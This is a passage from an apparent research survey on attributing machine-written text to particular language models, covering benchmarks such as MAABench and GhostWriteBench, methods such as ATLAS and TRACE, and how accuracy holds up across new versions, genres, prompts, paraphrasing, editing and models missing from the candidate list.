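Training favours any cue that separates the versions in the training set, whether or not the cue will last. Suppose an analyst trained boosted trees on the 2024 essays. The two Llama models used 4.5 and 5.5 contractions per 1,000 words, more than any other model in that set, so a tree might send every text above 4 to a leaf that favours Llama. Typical essays by Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 30, would land in the same leaf and get the same score, even though 30 is far outside the training data. The classifier would name Llama, possibly with high probability.

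Boosting can make the problem worse. Once a few strong cues have brought the training errors close to zero, further training gives other cues little weight. A weaker habit that would have lasted for several releases may then have almost no influence. Accuracy on familiar versions can't reveal this, because the strong cues still work there.

### Testing classifiers on later versions

Ko and colleagues built MAABench, a collection of 228,520 machine-written texts, to measure the loss. For each of five families, they trained on the oldest of four versions and tested on the three later ones.

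| Family | Version in the training set | Later versions, for testing only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash |
| Mistral | Small (January 2025) | Small 3.1, Small 3.2, Small (March 2026) |
| Llama | 3 (70B) | 3.1 and 3.3 (both 70B), 4 Scout |

Ko and colleagues built the prompts from human texts in six genres. They extracted a few details from each text, such as a news headline or a product's name and rating, and asked every model to write a piece from those details alone. Training used about 30,000 texts per family in four genres: news, Wikipedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. Patents and questions from the Stack Exchange forums appeared only in the tests. For those two genres, they also replaced the plain system prompt with one that assigned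 a role, such as a patent specialist, so the results combine the effects of a new genre and a new kind of prompt.

Ko and colleagues compared their own method, ATLAS, with nine others. Five of the nine run a text through unmodified language models, measure how well the models predict it, and train a small classifier on the resulting numbers. The other four, the trained encoders, fine-tune a neural network with seven billion parameters to sort texts by source. One of these four, Idiosyncrasies, is the method Sun and colleagues used on chatbot answers. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

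| Method | Type | Familiar texts | New genres and prompt | New versions | New versions, genres and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability | 44.4% | 45.3% | 35.2% | 31.9% |
| Binoculars | Predictability | 45.6% | 46.5% | 36.1% | 32.6% |
| GPT-who | Predictability | 58.6% | 55.3% | 41.7% | 39.9% |
| StatEnsemble | Predictability | 74.4% | 58.1% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Sniffer | Predictability | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |
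| OTBDetector | Trained encoder | 99.5% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 63.5% |
| DeTeCtive | Trained encoder | 99.5% | 94.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% |
| DA-MTL | Trained encoder | 99.6% | 95.3% | 71.1% | 65.0% |
| Idiosyncrasies | Trained encoder | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| ATLAS | Family likelihoods | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |

The trained encoders misidentified about one in 200 familiar texts and more than one in four texts from new versions. Their accuracy fell by about 28 points on new versions, compared with about five on new genres and a new prompt. The four encoders start from the same network and differ mainly in how it was trained, yet their scores on new versions are within two points of each other, so changing the training method in these ways evidently doesn't solve the problem. Training on 30 times as many texts from the old version helped a little, raising DeTeCtive's accuracy on new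 versions from 60% to 70%.

A change in model size matters far less. Ko and colleagues also used OpenTuringBench, an older collection of news articles by seven open models. One of its tests replaces the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models used in training, which have eight and seven billion parameters, with versions that have about 70 billion. ATLAS and three of the four encoders still scored above 99%. Most of McGovern and colleagues' evidence for a persistent family style also came from different sizes of one model.

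### How ATLAS compares families

A standard classifier learns to tell families apart. ATLAS instead learns to imitate each family separately, then checks which imitation fits the text best.

1. Start from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and freeze its weights.
2. For each family, add a small set of trainable adjustments to those weights, in a format called LoRA, and a trainable marker at the start of the text. All the families share one part of each adjustment. The trainable parts together amount to 0.33% of the model.
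3. Train each family's adjustments to predict the next token in that family's texts. The training never asks which family wrote a text.
4. Run the disputed text through the model once for each family, and record the probability that each version of the model gives to every token.
5. Score each family on each token, cap the score, and average over the text. The family with the highest average is the answer.

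The cap is in the scoring formula:

score(family, token) = product over the other families of [min(p(family) ÷ p(other family), 1)]^(1/T)

Here p is the probability that a family's version of the model gives to the token. A family scores 1 on a token if no other family gave the token a higher probability, however large its lead, and less than 1 otherwise. T is a temperature that controls how much small differences lower the score, and Ko and colleagues average the scores over temperatures of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

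Suppose a passage has eight tokens and the only candidates are Claude and GPT. The Claude version gives seven of the tokens twice the probability that the GPT version does. On the eighth token, perhaps an unusual name, the GPT version's probability is 1,000 times higher. Claude's advantage on the first seven tokens multiplies to 2⁷, or 128, so the whole passage is about eight times as probable under GPT. An ordinary comparison of likelihoods would therefore attribute the passage to GPT because of that one token. With the cap and a temperature of 1, Claude scores 1 on seven tokens and 0.001 on the eighth, which averages 0.88. GPT scores 0.5 on seven tokens and 1 on the eighth, which averages 0.56. Averaged over all four temperatures, Claude still leads by 0.89 to 0.77.

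In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training texts per family, Ko and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes on new versions. The best trained encoder scored 68.8%. A simple form of ATLAS, in which the families shared all weight adjustments and differed only in the marker, scored 76.1%. Separate adjustments for each family raised this to 78.2%, and adding the cap raised it to 82.8%. Much of the advantage comes from modelling each family's writing instead of the differences between families, which fits the explanation that classifiers learn differences that don't last.

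Most of ATLAS's remaining errors were texts wrongly attributed to Claude. It attributed 32.5% of the texts from new Gemini versions and 13.7% of those from new GPT versions to Claude, while it recognised more than 92% of Claude's own. Since each family supplied the same number of texts, at most 68% of the texts it labelled "Claude" were Claude's. When the genres and prompt were also new, the two error rates rose to 52.5% and 24.2%, and the limit fell to 57%. A "Claude" label from a classifier with outdated examples is much weaker evidence than an accuracy of 84.3% suggests.

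One possible reason is the choice of training versions. Opus 4.6 is the only one of the five from 2026. If models from different companies have drifted in the same direction, as Rudnicka and Juzek's results suggest, a 2026 Gemini model may resemble Opus 4.6 more than it resembles Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and colleagues did not test this. They did compare ATLAS with OTBDetector release by release. Both lost accuracy as the versions got further from the training version, and their accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points on the newest GPT version.

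The alternative is to keep the classifier up to date. *When New Generators Arrive* (2026) compares ways of adding a newly released model to a trained classifier. On social-science texts, its method, RidgeFT, averaged 0.887 out of 1 with one of the two neural networks tested, while six other updating methods averaged 0.814 to 0.870. The models added were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1. All such methods also require someone to collect texts from each new release first.

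### How different are two models in one family?

If two versions of a model write almost identically, a classifier trained on one should work on the other. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* measures how easily versions from the same family can be told apart. Nineteen models answered 799 open-ended prompts. For each pair of versions from the same family, a logistic regression trained on the answers to four-fifths of the prompts, then predicted which version wrote each remaining answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

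The study used four kinds of evidence, first separately and then together. In the table, "Layout" means 25 counts of features such as length, headings, punctuation and repeated phrases. "Style" covers measures of vocabulary, plus part-of-speech sequences. "Words" means weighted counts of words, word pairs and short runs of characters. "Embedding" is the output of an OpenAI embedding model for the whole answer.

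| Pair | Difference | Layout | Style | Words | Embedding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Size | 55.4% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 55.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Size | 56.5% | 58.5% | 57.8% | 54.4% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Size | 59.0% | 64.3% | 71.2% | 59.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Size | 63.5% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 70.7% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B | Version | 60.3% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
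| DeepSeek V4 Flash, original and July update | Version | 58.1% | 62.8% | 68.3% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Mistral Small, January 2025 and 3.2 | Version | 74.3% | 86.1% | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 | Both | 69.7% | 69.9% | 77.3% | 79.5% | 82.9% |

Models in the same family are hard to tell apart in some families and easy in others. Word counts are usually the strongest single kind of evidence, and combining all four kinds often raises accuracy by a few points. For comparison, the same method using all four picked the correct family out of eight 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing.

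The two Mistral versions differ a great deal but can still be identified as one family. MAABench has the January 2025 release in its training set and version 3.2 in its tests, and ATLAS still recognised at least 76% of the texts from new Mistral versions. Attribution depends on whether the new version is still closer to its own family than to the other candidates.

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Three student models were still easy to distinguish from their teachers by their writing.

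| Teacher and student | Layout | Style | Words | Embedding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 66.7% | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.7% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | 69.9% | 68.0% | 69.8% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The near-perfect scores for the NeMo pair probably come from one model writing much longer or more repetitive answers than the other, rather than from differences in style. Layout counts still separated the two models 98.4% of the time after the researchers removed all formatting, punctuation and capital letters, which left little to count except length and repetition.

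Even training with no connection to prose can change how a model writes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 mathematics problems at a time, then applied the change at seven strengths, from 5% to 100%. On the general prompts, word counts distinguished the altered models from the originals 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, averaged over the strengths. Neighbouring strengths were nearly indistinguishable, at 52% for Llama and 57% for Qwen. A series of small updates, each hard to notice, could therefore make a model very different from the version in a classifier's training set.

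In all these pairwise tests, the classifier trains on answers from both versions. The tests therefore show how much two versions differ, but not whether a classifier trained on only one would recognise the other.

### Recognising the company but not the version

Recent chatbots can name the source of a text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five language models one text at a time and asked for the company, family and version of the model that wrote it, without providing a list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models by 11 companies, released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote up to 75 pieces, including stories based on 25 of StoryScope's prompts.

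Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 97.8%. Opus 5.5 recognised GPT-6.1 Sol as OpenAI's 94.7% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon as Google's 98.7% of the time, although both came out after it. The styles of the three largest families therefore seem to stay more recognisable after updates than MAABench suggests. The comparison is loose, since a chatbot's training data probably include writing from many versions of each family, and the texts were much longer than MAABench's 90 to 220 words.

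These figures are recall, and precision was poor. Fable 5.2's "Anthropic" answers were right 51% of the time and its "OpenAI" answers 39% of the time, because it also gave those answers for many texts from smaller companies.

Fable 5.2 correctly identified the exact version for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. For the 2026 models, it usually named an older model from the same company.

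Some families also changed abruptly from one release to the next. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 named the right company for successive versions.

| Company | Version | Released | Right company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93.3% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77.3% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 89.3% |
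| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 14.7% |

Fable 5.2 attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. Desai and colleagues found signs that Kimi's style had really changed, and that Fable 5.2 wasn't just falling back on a well-known name for an unfamiliar model. The three strongest judges noted the same dry wit in K3's texts as in Claude's, and far less of it in earlier Kimi versions. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. Training on Claude's outputs could cause this, and Desai and colleagues point to public reports that Moonshot did so. Kimi K2.5 is one of StoryScope's five models, so what its narrative classifier learned about Kimi may already be out of date.

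### Narrative features and later versions

StoryScope includes only one version from each family, so it cannot show whether narrative features carry over from one release to the next. MAABench includes successive versions, but its texts are too short for much plot, and none of its ten methods uses boosted trees on interpretable features. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained such a classifier on one set of versions and tested it on the next, using either narrative features or surface style.

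The closest evidence is indirect. Desai and colleagues asked their judges to explain each answer and collected the habits they often cited for each company. Opus 5.5's explanations often mentioned that Claude's stories end quietly and return to their opening, which is compatible with the flat escalation and epilogues that Russell and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the collection pools four Claude versions, including Sonnet 4.6, and a habit could qualify by appearing in a quarter of a company's stories, so one version could in principle account for it. Gemini 4 Argon's explanations for the same stories mostly cited sentence-level habits, such as repeating a word for emphasis, but also mentioned that GPT's stories keep the climax understated. If newer GPT versions escalate less than GPT-5.4 did, flat escalation will point less clearly to Claude.

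The stories needed for a first direct test already exist. Desai and colleagues have 844 stories that 34 models, including GPT-5.4 and three of its successors, wrote from 25 of StoryScope's prompts. An analyst could retrain StoryScope's classifier without those prompts, have Gemini 3 Flash answer the same questions about the new stories, and compare how often the classifier recognises GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Scoring all the stories would cost about $25 at StoryScope's rate of less than three cents a story. With only 25 stories per model, a recall of 60% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the test could reveal a sharp drop like Kimi K3's but not a gradual decline.

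## Different prompts, genres and edits

A classifier can also misidentify text from a model version it was trained on, because a model writes differently when asked for another kind of text, given a role to play or told to revise a draft. Researchers test this either by training a classifier on ordinary texts and testing it on changed ones, or by changing the training texts as well. The first method measures how well an existing classifier would work on changed texts. A good score on the second shows only that traces of the source remain, which is easier to achieve.

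### New prompts and tasks

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* collected answers to four sets of about 200 prompts from one model in each of eight families. Its classifier named the right family 81.4% of the time when its training data included other prompts from all four sets. When it was trained on three sets and tested on the fourth, its average accuracy was 75.5%, a loss close to the five points or so that trained encoders lost on MAABench's new genres and prompt. Two of the sets came from the same collection, so the classifier had trained on similar prompts when tested on either one, and its accuracy on them was 84.2% and 81.4%. Its accuracy on the other two was 68.6% and 67.9%, which is probably a better guide to how it would do on unfamiliar prompts.

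The kind of task mattered more. One of the harder sets had 40 prompts for each of five tasks, and the table shows accuracy for each kind of evidence. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Task | Layout | Style | Words | Embedding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a concept | 62.2% | 72.8% | 87.5% | 55.0% | 84.7% |
| Argue or give advice | 82.2% | 87.8% | 96.3% | 72.2% | 95.3% |
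| Write a story or scene | 53.1% | 64.1% | 90.6% | 68.8% | 87.8% |
| Rewrite a given passage | 29.1% | 25.9% | 27.8% | 30.3% | 35.9% |
| Combine four given sources | 28.4% | 26.6% | 34.7% | 26.3% | 39.4% |

A classifier using word counts identified the model family behind a story nine times out of ten, even though it had trained on other sets of prompts. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt supplied the material, because a model that rewrites a passage keeps its content and has fewer choices to make. A model would therefore be much harder to identify from a manuscript it edited than from a story it wrote from scratch. This matters in publishing disputes such as the one over *Shy Girl*, where Ballard says an acquaintance used AI while editing the book.

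Two models seemed to remain recognisable when sources were combined. The classifier identified all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts and 90% of Llama 4 Maverick's, but at most 40% of any other model's. These figures measure recall, which would also be high if the classifier labelled too many texts as Claude or Llama.

The researchers also measured how much a shared prompt obscured the differences between models. For each prompt, they subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers from each answer's embedding, which removes what the answers have in common. Accuracy from embeddings rose from 30.3% to 48.8% on rewriting and from 26.3% to 53.1% on combining sources. The models' habits were therefore still present in the embeddings, but content fixed by the prompt had obscured them. Payam likewise found that StoryScope's shared prompts made different models' stories more alike. The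 subtraction does not work on a single suspect manuscript, because it requires the other models' answers to the same prompt.

### Roles and hidden instructions

Companies often give a chatbot a role through its system prompt. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether models given the same role can still be told apart, using a system in which several models assess political statements. Models in such systems can favour other models, and one proposed remedy is to remove their names from the prompts. This works only if the writing doesn't reveal which model wrote it.

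Dietrich fine-tuned T5, a small neural network, to identify which source wrote an analysis of a political statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 statements five times under identical instructions. A fifth class pooled analyses by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3. Macro-F1 was 0.991 when no statement appeared in both the training and validation texts, and 0.978 on 24 further statements, where Gemini had the lowest F1 (0.945). Performance levelled off at about 440 training texts.

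The instructions were the same in training and test, and only the statements changed. The result therefore shows that models still differ when given the same role, but not that a classifier trained on one role would work on another. Some of the cues may be specific to the role. For example, an earlier analysis of the same system found that GPT-5.2 kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated", which would be little help in recognising GPT-5.2 in a novel.

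Dietrich also had language models do the attribution, choosing among the four commercial families. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70.4% of the time without examples and 99.6% with 40 labelled ones, whereas Llama 3.3 70B reached only 38.7% with examples. Dietrich suggests that Claude may have an advantage because it recognises its own writing. The detailed results give this little support, since without examples Claude identified 96.9% of Gemini's analyses but only 79.1% of its own.

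White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) varied the models' roles in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*. A small Qwen model held ordinary conversations with six models, each under 40 different system prompts, on 70 topics such as customer support and negotiation. A linear classifier using word counts, character counts and style measures identified the model 98% of the time. It separated the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS with 95% accuracy. White and colleagues describe the split between training and test data only as five-fold cross-validation, so the classifier was probably trained on conversations under every system prompt in the test data.

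System prompts can also be partly identified from the text a model writes. Given two candidate prompts, a classifier using word counts picked the right one 91.4% of the time on average. It distinguished a prompt from its two-sentence summary almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell below 80% when the alternative was a paraphrase. Choosing among many prompts was harder, and a fine-tuned Qwen model struggled to exceed 63% accuracy. An analyst who collects all of one model's training texts under a single system prompt may therefore mistake the prompt's effects for the model's own style.

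White and colleagues then trained a network to decide whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so 0.5 is chance. On system prompts absent from training, AUC was 0.77 for one pair of conversations and 0.94 when they combined 50 conversations per agent. They ran their robustness checks on this task, with GPT-4.1 nano as the model behind the agents:

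- Removing punctuation or changing the topics cost less than 0.03.
- Having GPT-4o mini rewrite every reply cost 0.10.
- Using only the first reply instead of the first three lowered AUC from 0.87 to 0.69.

The pairs in these checks differed only in system prompt, so the results show how durable the traces left by a role are, not the traces left by a model.

Operators also choose the *sampling temperature*, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Shan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 1,000 texts at each of three temperatures, keeping the prompts and all other settings fixed. A classifier distinguished the texts from human writing with 82.2% accuracy at a temperature of 0.3, 80.7% at 0.7 and 79.5% at 1.0. Lexical diversity was the most important feature each time, while entropy fell from second to fifth. In the conversation-matching test, temperature changed AUC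 by less than 0.03. Neither experiment shows whether a classifier trained on a model's texts at one temperature would recognise its texts at another.

### Imitating a particular writer

A role prompt asks a model to write like a type of person, whereas *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* asked six models to write like 100 particular Amazon reviewers. The researchers split six reviews by each person into two groups of three. They gave a model one group at a time, about 2,100 words, and asked for a new review in a different product category. One prompt only asked the model to learn the style. A longer one listed what to imitate, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and forbade copying. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

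The researchers judged the imitations with an embedding model trained to represent authors' styles. Pairs of reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, compared with 0.371 for pairs by different people, and a threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups.

| Model | Average distance from the reviewer's examples | Share below the dividing line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
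| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.45 to 0.48 | 0% |

The researchers selected the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles. Five of the six models came significantly closer to the more consistent ones, so success rates would probably be lower for ordinary reviewers.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the examples under the simple prompt, and 690 under the prompt that forbade copying. No other model had more than 47. The researchers also compared each reviewer's own two groups of reviews and found 58 exact matches, although that comparison covered more text. In one near-match, Gemini kept a reviewer's complaint about "convincing fitbit" to add a feature and replaced the company's name with "the developers". Judged by a distance score alone, such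 copying would have looked like good imitation.

The models remained easy to tell apart while they were imitating. A random forest classified each review as the work of one of the six models or a human reviewer, with all the reviews linked to one person kept in the same fold. Its accuracy was 86.7% using counts of words and word pairs, and 86.5% using the style embeddings. It recognised more than 95% of the human reviews but less than 74% of Gemini's, which it most often mistook for human ones, as one would expect given how many human sentences they contain. It also often confused the two GPT models with each other.

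This classifier was trained and tested on imitations. Its results show that the models kept detectable habits when they tried to write like someone else, but not that a classifier trained on their ordinary reviews would have found those habits in the imitations.

The SHAP ranking for word counts gives some idea of those habits. Most of the top-ranked words were contractions, led by *I've* and *it's*, though the type of apostrophe may explain some of these rankings. The program kept capitals, and *The*, *It* and *If* also ranked highly. These usually start a sentence, so the classifier probably relied partly on how sentences begin. *Great* ranked second for human reviewers and fifteenth for Claude but was on no other model's list, and *My* was only on DeepSeek's. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and a word like *great* is more typical of product reviews than of writing in general.

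### Other languages

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* used GPT-4o mini to translate its prompts into Persian and Chinese, and the eight models answered in those languages. A classifier trained and tested in one language identified the correct model 86.4% of the time in Persian, 83.6% in Chinese and 81.4% in English.

Little of this carried over between languages. Classifiers trained in one language and tested in another averaged 33.4%, ranging from 19.7% (Persian to English) to 39.0% (English to Chinese). The researchers left out word counts, which are tied to a language and its script. Measures of style did worst, at 15% to 23%, partly because the program that labels parts of speech was built for English.

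Paraphrasing the answers in full left the average at 33.9%, but removing their formatting, capitals, punctuation and a few words from each end lowered it to 24.1%. Transfer between languages therefore seems to depend more on how a model lays out an answer than on how it words it.

### Removing cues, paraphrasing and shortening

The researchers altered the answers step by step and recomputed every feature after each change. For the paraphrases, GPT-4o mini reworded the text without information about which model had written it, keeping the length and paragraph structure roughly the same.

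| Version of the answers | Layout | Style | Words | Embedding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| First and last words cut (15 at each end of most answers) | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting removed as well | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols removed as well | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
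| About a third of the sentences paraphrased | 50.9% | 58.2% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 77.9% |
| Whole answer paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Whole answer paraphrased, then all the cuts and removals | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Removing visible cues halved the accuracy of the layout features, while word counts were still 67.8% accurate. Paraphrasing also lowered the accuracy of word counts by about 12 points, but it barely affected the layout features because the paraphraser was instructed to keep the structure. Even after both changes, the classifier was right more than four times as often as random guessing.

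The classifier appears to have been trained on texts altered in the same way as the test texts, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment with paraphrased chatbot answers. The 55.9% therefore measures how well a classifier can identify the model from what remains after the alteration, and one trained on the original answers would probably do worse on the altered texts.

Differences between models of one family were more easily lost in editing. For six pairs of Llama models, accuracy was 62–71% on the original answers and 55–60% after paraphrasing and removal, compared with 50% for guessing. An edited text may still contain evidence of the model's family when little evidence remains of its version or size.

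To measure the effect of length, the researchers took the paraphrased and stripped answers that had at least 400 words and varied how much of each they gave the classifier. Accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle, and about 27% with 50 words from the end. It rose steadily to about 50% with the full answer, and the end was the most informative part at every length tried. Sun and colleagues had found the opening very revealing in unaltered answers, but here the paraphraser had reworded the openings and the researchers had then cut the first 15 words.

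Short texts are not always this hard to attribute. Trained encoders identified MAABench's familiar short texts almost perfectly, but those texts were unaltered, and the encoders had far more training texts per family than the classifier here, which had fewer than 700.

### Editing prose and editing drafts

Narrative features should do best when someone edits a story's prose but not its plot. Russell and colleagues tested this on 278 stories by Gemini. They had Gemini find and rewrite passages with seven faults common in AI prose, including clichés, redundant explanation and purple prose, guided by 25 examples from professional writers. The narrative classifier's macro-F1 fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

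That score is for telling human stories from AI stories. The six-way classifier already had trouble separating Gemini from DeepSeek in unedited stories, and the experiment did not test whether it could still identify Gemini after the edits. Gemini also wrote, edited and scored the stories. A different model, or a human editor willing to cut whole scenes, might change more of the answers.

Shan and colleagues also studied texts written by people and edited by models. They had three open models revise 1,000 human texts from their collection under 31 instructions, from correcting the spelling to adding detail. After setting some texts aside for training, they analysed 273,420 edited versions using the same 14 style features as before.

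Generated texts had much higher lexical diversity and entropy than human texts, whereas editing raised lexical diversity slightly and lowered entropy slightly. As a result, a classifier trained to separate human texts from fully generated ones missed most edited texts. It flagged 8.5% of those with at most a fifth of their words changed as AI, and 32.4% of those with 60% to 80% changed.

Training on edited texts helped, but the style features separated edited texts from generated ones (AUC 0.98) better than from human ones (0.80). EditLens, a neural network built to recognise AI editing, reached 0.85 on edited versus generated texts and 0.97 on edited versus human texts. It uses the words themselves, some of which are signs of editing. *Notably*, for example, was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in the human ones.

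Shan and colleagues report that editing changes lexical density, the share of words that carry content, more than any other feature. Their figures conflict on the direction of the change. Lexical density falls by a very large amount overall but rises for seven of the eight types of edit, so it is not yet a dependable sign of editing.

The traces of editing differed by model. GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy, unlike Llama and Qwen, and kept the texts at about their original length. Such differences might help a classifier identify which model edited a draft, but the experiment tested only whether a model had edited it.

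## Texts from models outside the candidate list

A publisher checking a manuscript cannot be sure the classifier's list includes the model that wrote it. StoryScope's list has five models, while Desai and colleagues collected texts from 34, and anyone can make a new model by retraining an open one. *Open-set attribution* allows for this by letting the classifier answer "none of these".

### Why a closed-set classifier still looks confident

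Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the listed candidates and depend only on the gaps between their scores. In the simplified example with two features, a story with flat escalation and an epilogue scored 2.6 for Claude and 0 for each of the five other sources, so Claude's probability was 0.73. A story with all six scores 3 points lower, at −0.4 for Claude and −3 for each of the others, would give Claude the same probability.

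SHAP doesn't reveal that a story came from an unlisted model, because it only divides the classifier's score among the features. If an unlisted model also writes flat escalation and epilogues, its stories get SHAP values of 1.8 and 0.8 for those features, as Claude's do. The plot correctly shows why the score for Claude is high, but it cannot show that a model outside the list writes the same way.

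### Ways to reject every candidate

The simplest remedy is to accept the top candidate only if its probability exceeds a threshold, say 0.9, and otherwise give no answer. This rejects both stories above, including the one that Claude may have written, and it still misattributes any text from an unlisted model when the top candidate's probability exceeds 0.9.

Another test measures how far the text is from known texts by the leading candidate. A story can be closer to Claude's stories than to any other source's and still be far from all of Claude's.

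A classifier can also have an extra class for unknown sources. According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), this helps avoid overconfident errors when attributing AI-generated images, but such methods focus on classifying the known generators correctly.

SCOUT, the method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, identifies the teacher of a distilled model from the model's answers to many prompts. For each candidate, it measures how far the answers are from that candidate's usual grammatical sequences, then adjusts for how far the other candidates typically are. It accepts the closest candidate only if the next closest is sufficiently farther away.

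In tests on small models with known teachers, SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 of 19 models trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. With the true teacher removed from the list, SCOUT correctly gave no answer for all 38 models. An older classifier with a threshold added wrongly accepted a candidate for 11 of the 19 mathematics models. But SCOUT had 200 answers per set of prompts, and a publisher usually has one manuscript.

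Some methods add new models to the candidate list instead of rejecting texts from unknown ones. Fu, Chen and colleagues (*FDLLM*, 2025) collected 90,000 texts from 20 models and trained a classifier on some of them. They report 95% average accuracy on "unseen" models such as GPT-4.1, but only after updating the classifier with labelled texts from those models. This helps only when the analyst already knows which model to add.

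An analyst who suspects one particular model doesn't need a candidate list. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether most of a set of code samples came from one named model, using the probability that the model assigns to each sample. The test needs those probabilities and multiple samples, so it doesn't suit a single novel from a commercial chatbot.

### Books by unlisted models

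*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested rejection on novel-length texts. Its collection, GhostWriteBench, has 325 books by ten models, averaging 49,000 words. Each model wrote an outline and then the book in segments, using a running summary and, as examples, extracts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. To remove clues such as titles, the researchers cut 1,500 tokens from each end of every book. They then left each model out of training in turn and tested whether a method would reject that model's books.

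The proposed method, TRACE, uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to calculate the entropy of the next-token prediction at every token in a book. Entropy is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. TRACE plots each token's entropy against the previous token's and smooths the points into a 50-by-50 map. It then compares a disputed book's map with every training book's map and assigns it the label of the closest match, if the two are similar enough. A version that used each token's rank in GPT-2's predictions instead of entropy did much worse.

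The table shows macro-F1 for models with 10 to 35 training books. Every method used a threshold set on a few additional books by the listed models. The two TRACE rows differ only in how maps are compared.

| Method | Listed model, familiar genre | Listed model, new genre | Unlisted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and part-of-speech n-grams | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| BERT-AA (neural network) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
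| TopFormer (neural network) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| DeTeCtive (neural network) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, distance between maps | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TRACE, angles between map surfaces | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Most methods lost about ten points or less on a new genre, but between 33 and 68 on texts from an unlisted model. TRACE scored 0.58 on unlisted models and DeTeCtive scored 0.49, but TRACE's lead is uncertain because these scores varied by 0.20 and 0.22, respectively, across three random splits.

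The n-gram method's main problem seems to be its threshold. On a balanced mix of texts from listed and unlisted models, its confidence separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.90, almost as good as TRACE's 0.92. But the best threshold on the development books was 0.40 in two splits and 0.75 in the third, so a threshold that suits one list of candidates may not suit another.

Some unlisted models were much harder to reject than others. The distance version of TRACE scored 0.99 when DeepSeek was the unlisted model and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.22 and 0.17 for two Qwen models. This may be partly because one Qwen model could remain on the list when the other was left out. Naming another model from the same family would still be useful to someone who only needs to identify the family.

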